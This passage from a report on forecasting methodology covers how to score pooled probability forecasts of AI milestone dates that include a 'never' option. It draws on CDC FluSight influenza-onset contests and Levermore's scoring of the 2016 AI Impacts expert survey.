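| No arrival by year 20, log score | −0.76 | −0.48 |

Of the linear pool's 4.0, 0.4 comes from the years before arrival and 3.7 from the 12 years after it (the parts don't sum exactly because of rounding). The log score of −3.57 is the logarithm of 2.8%, the pool's probability for the eighth year.

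The same pool wins on both scores in each case, but one outcome is very weak evidence. The two-part pool gave arrival in the eighth year a probability of 2.0%, so an arrival then favors the linear pool by only 1.4 to 1. Even if the linear pool's probabilities were exactly right, favoring it by 20 to 1 would take about 40 independent milestones like this one, on average (own arithmetic).

### What a milestone that hasn't arrived can show

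If year 20 passes without an arrival, the forecasts still get a score based on the probability they gave to "not yet". The linear pool gave it 47%. Moving all 47 points to "never", or all of them to year 21, would leave every score in the table unchanged. Jonkers and colleagues prove more generally that even a perfect expected score shows only that the forecast is right about dates within the period of observation.

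Waiting longer is a very slow way to choose between a curve that includes "never" and one that doesn't. C's own curve includes it, while the gamma curve fitted earlier to C's probabilities eventually reaches 100%. The probability of a wait of more than 50 years is 77% under C's curve and 76% under the gamma curve, and for more than 100 years it is 67% and 60%, so neither wait would help much in choosing between them. Only a wait of more than 1,000 years, with probabilities of 60% and 2%, would be good evidence for C's curve (own arithmetic).

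An analyst should also score the milestones that haven't arrived. If a milestone arrives in year 8, A's log score is −3.0 and C's is −5.1. If it hasn't arrived by year 20, A's score is −2.8 and C's is −0.1 (own arithmetic). Scoring only the milestones that arrived would leave out the cases where C does well.

The choice of scoring date can also bias the results. When observation ends at varying times, Jonkers and colleagues assume that the end of observation carries no information about when the event would have happened. Scoring a survey because a famous milestone has just been reached breaks that assumption and makes the early forecasters look better than they are. An analyst also should not use a forecast's own tail to fill in unobserved outcomes. In simulations by Jonkers and colleagues, scores with weights taken from the forecast sometimes ranked a worse forecast above the true one.

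### Scoring a conditional forecast

A conditional forecast is scored only if its condition holds. Even then, comparing its score with that of an unconditional forecast is unfair. For example, rescaling the linear pool to condition on arrival within 20 years raises its probability for the eighth year from 2.8% to 5.3%. If the milestone arrives in that year, the log score improves from −3.57 to −2.94, although the forecaster knows nothing new. If the milestone doesn't arrive within 20 years, the unconditional forecast scores −0.76 and the conditional forecast isn't scored.

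The comparison is easy to correct under the log score, provided the forecaster also states a probability for the condition. The linear pool assigns a 53% probability to arrival within 20 years, and the logarithm of 0.53 is −0.63. Adding this to −2.94 returns the original −3.57 (own arithmetic). An analyst can therefore score the "whether" and "when" parts of a forecast separately and see which one went wrong.

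Before scoring a forecast that is conditional on "no substantial deliberate slowdown", somebody has to decide whether the condition held. If a company pauses training for two weeks, the slowdown is deliberate, but people will disagree about whether it was substantial, and those whose forecasts missed have a motive to say it was. The forecasters should agree in advance on who decides.

### Flu seasons that never start

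Influenza forecasting is the closest tested precedent for pooling dates with a "never" option. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has run a contest called FluSight since the 2013/14 season. Among other things, teams forecast the week a region's flu season starts, defined as the first of at least three consecutive weeks in which the share of doctor's visits for flu-like illness is at or above the region's baseline. In some seasons a region never meets this definition, so teams give a probability to each week and one to "no onset".

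*A collaborative multiyear, multimodel assessment of seasonal influenza forecasting* (Reich, Brooks and colleagues, 2019) compared 22 models over seven seasons, from 2010/11 to 2016/17. It covered ten regions and the country as a whole, which made 77 cases, 9 of them without an onset. A model's score is the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to what happened, counting the weeks just before and after the true one as correct. For onset, the models averaged 0.15 and the best scored 0.33. A baseline that repeated the historical pattern every week scored 0.11, and only 8 of the 22 models beat it in at least six of the seven seasons. Onset was the hardest of the three season-long targets, as the models averaged 0.23 for the week of the peak and 0.20 for its height.

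Even deciding when a season had started was sometimes difficult. In New York and New Jersey in 2015/16, the data first put the onset in the second week of 2016, then in the 51st week of 2015, and finally in the fourth week of 2016.

*Collaborative efforts to forecast seasonal influenza in the United States, 2015–2016* (McGowan, Biggerstaff and colleagues, 2019) provides the most direct evidence on pooling. For national onset, the simple average of 14 models scored 0.115, while the median model scored 0.037. The best individual model scored 0.179 and was the only one to beat the historical average, which scored 0.108.

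Beating the median model is easier than it looks, because a linear pool always gets at least the average log score of its members (the logarithm of an average is never below the average of the logarithms). Four of the models also entered late and received the minimum score for each week they missed. The historical average is a better benchmark, and the pool's lead over it was tiny. An onset occurred nationally and in all ten regions that season, so "no onset" was never the right answer in this comparison.

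Reich, McGowan and colleagues (2019), in *Accuracy of real-time multi-model ensemble forecasts for seasonal influenza in the U.S.*, tested whether weighting models improves a pooled forecast. They built five pools from 21 models. Each pool was a weighted average of the models' bin probabilities, with weights set using the seven past seasons. The pool they chose in advance for 2017/18 scored 0.337 across all targets, against 0.321 for the CDC's unweighted average of 28 models. They note that an unweighted average can still be used in a new pandemic, when no model has a track record.

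FluSight's scoring rule had two flaws that an AI contest should avoid:

- Forecasters could gain by misreporting, because the neighboring weeks counted as correct. Bracher (2019), in *An extended note on the multibin logarithmic score used in the FluSight competitions*, warns that this may encourage dishonest forecasts. Someone who gives weeks 9 and 11 a 50% chance each does better by putting 100% on week 10, which is correct either way. As long as "no onset" counts only for itself, the honest probability for it is still the best one to report (own arithmetic).
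- The organizers replaced any log score below −10 with −10, since an outcome with zero probability would otherwise score minus infinity. As *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020) points out, the score is then no longer proper. In the 22-model comparison the floor applied to 0.8% of scores. Requiring a small minimum probability in every bin would be a better way to deal with a flat "never".

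The flu results show that a linear pool with a separate bin for "never" works in practice. They also suggest that equal weights lose little accuracy when the forecasters have no track record.

The flu results don't show that averaging probabilities beats the other treatments, because none of the five pools averaged dates or pooled "whether" and "when" separately. Forecasting flu is also much easier than forecasting AI. A flu season ends within months, so "no onset" can be confirmed, and past seasons show how common it is (about 12% of the 77 cases). Teams update every week, and the scores include forecasts made up to six weeks after the onset. Reich and colleagues warn against using their results to predict accuracy in a flu pandemic, which is much more like seasonal flu than the arrival of a machine that can do every job.

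### The 2016 survey of AI researchers

The AI Impacts survey of 2016 asked for dates for 32 narrow tasks, such as folding laundry or writing good Python code, as well as for the distant milestones. Levermore (2023) scored the median answers of the respondents who gave a year for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. The survey asked when a leading lab could do each task within a year if it tried, so Levermore took the forecasts for five and a half years ahead and checked them a year later, in February 2023. He judged that AI had done 10 of the tasks, compared with the roughly 9 that the researchers had expected.

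He counted the other 22 as "not yet" on the scoring date. The Brier score was 0.21, where 0 is perfect and answering 50% to everything gives 0.25. Making all the dates 1.5 times further away would have raised the score to about 0.27, and making them 1.5 times closer would have raised it to 0.29. Shuffling the forecasts among the tasks gave 0.31.

That result is respectable but not strong, because someone who gave every task a 31% chance, the share that AI had done, would also have scored 0.21 (own arithmetic), though nobody knew that share in 2016. Levermore rounded most probabilities down to the last level reached, so a task with a 10% date of 3 years and a 50% date of 10 years counted as 10%. He says this penalizes the researchers unfairly. AI had done six of the 24 tasks that he scored at 10%.

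The score also depends heavily on individual verdicts about whether a task has been done. Levermore scored writing a high school essay that would get high marks as not done, but in a comment on another copy of his post, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, he wrote that he thought GPT-4 could do it. Changing that verdict would raise the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.24 by this report's calculation, about as much as dividing the time to every forecast date by 1.2.

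Levermore scored only one treatment, the median of the dates, which is the main limit on what the results show about how to pool. Anyone with the individual answers could pool them with the other methods and score the results on the same 32 tasks. The differences would probably be small, since there are fewer tasks than the 40 or so in the calculation above and they are far from independent. One advance in language models can lead to several being completed at once.

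High accuracy on such tasks would also be weak evidence of accuracy on HLMI or FAOL. Levermore found no evidence on whether people who forecast well over a few years also do so over decades, and "never" was a plausible answer for few of the 32 tasks.

The other half of the 2016 sample gave probabilities for 10, 20 and 50 years. Levermore left those answers out because none of the dates had come. The ten-year date passed in mid-2026. If labs again get a year to show what was feasible, the ten-year forecasts can be scored in mid-2027.
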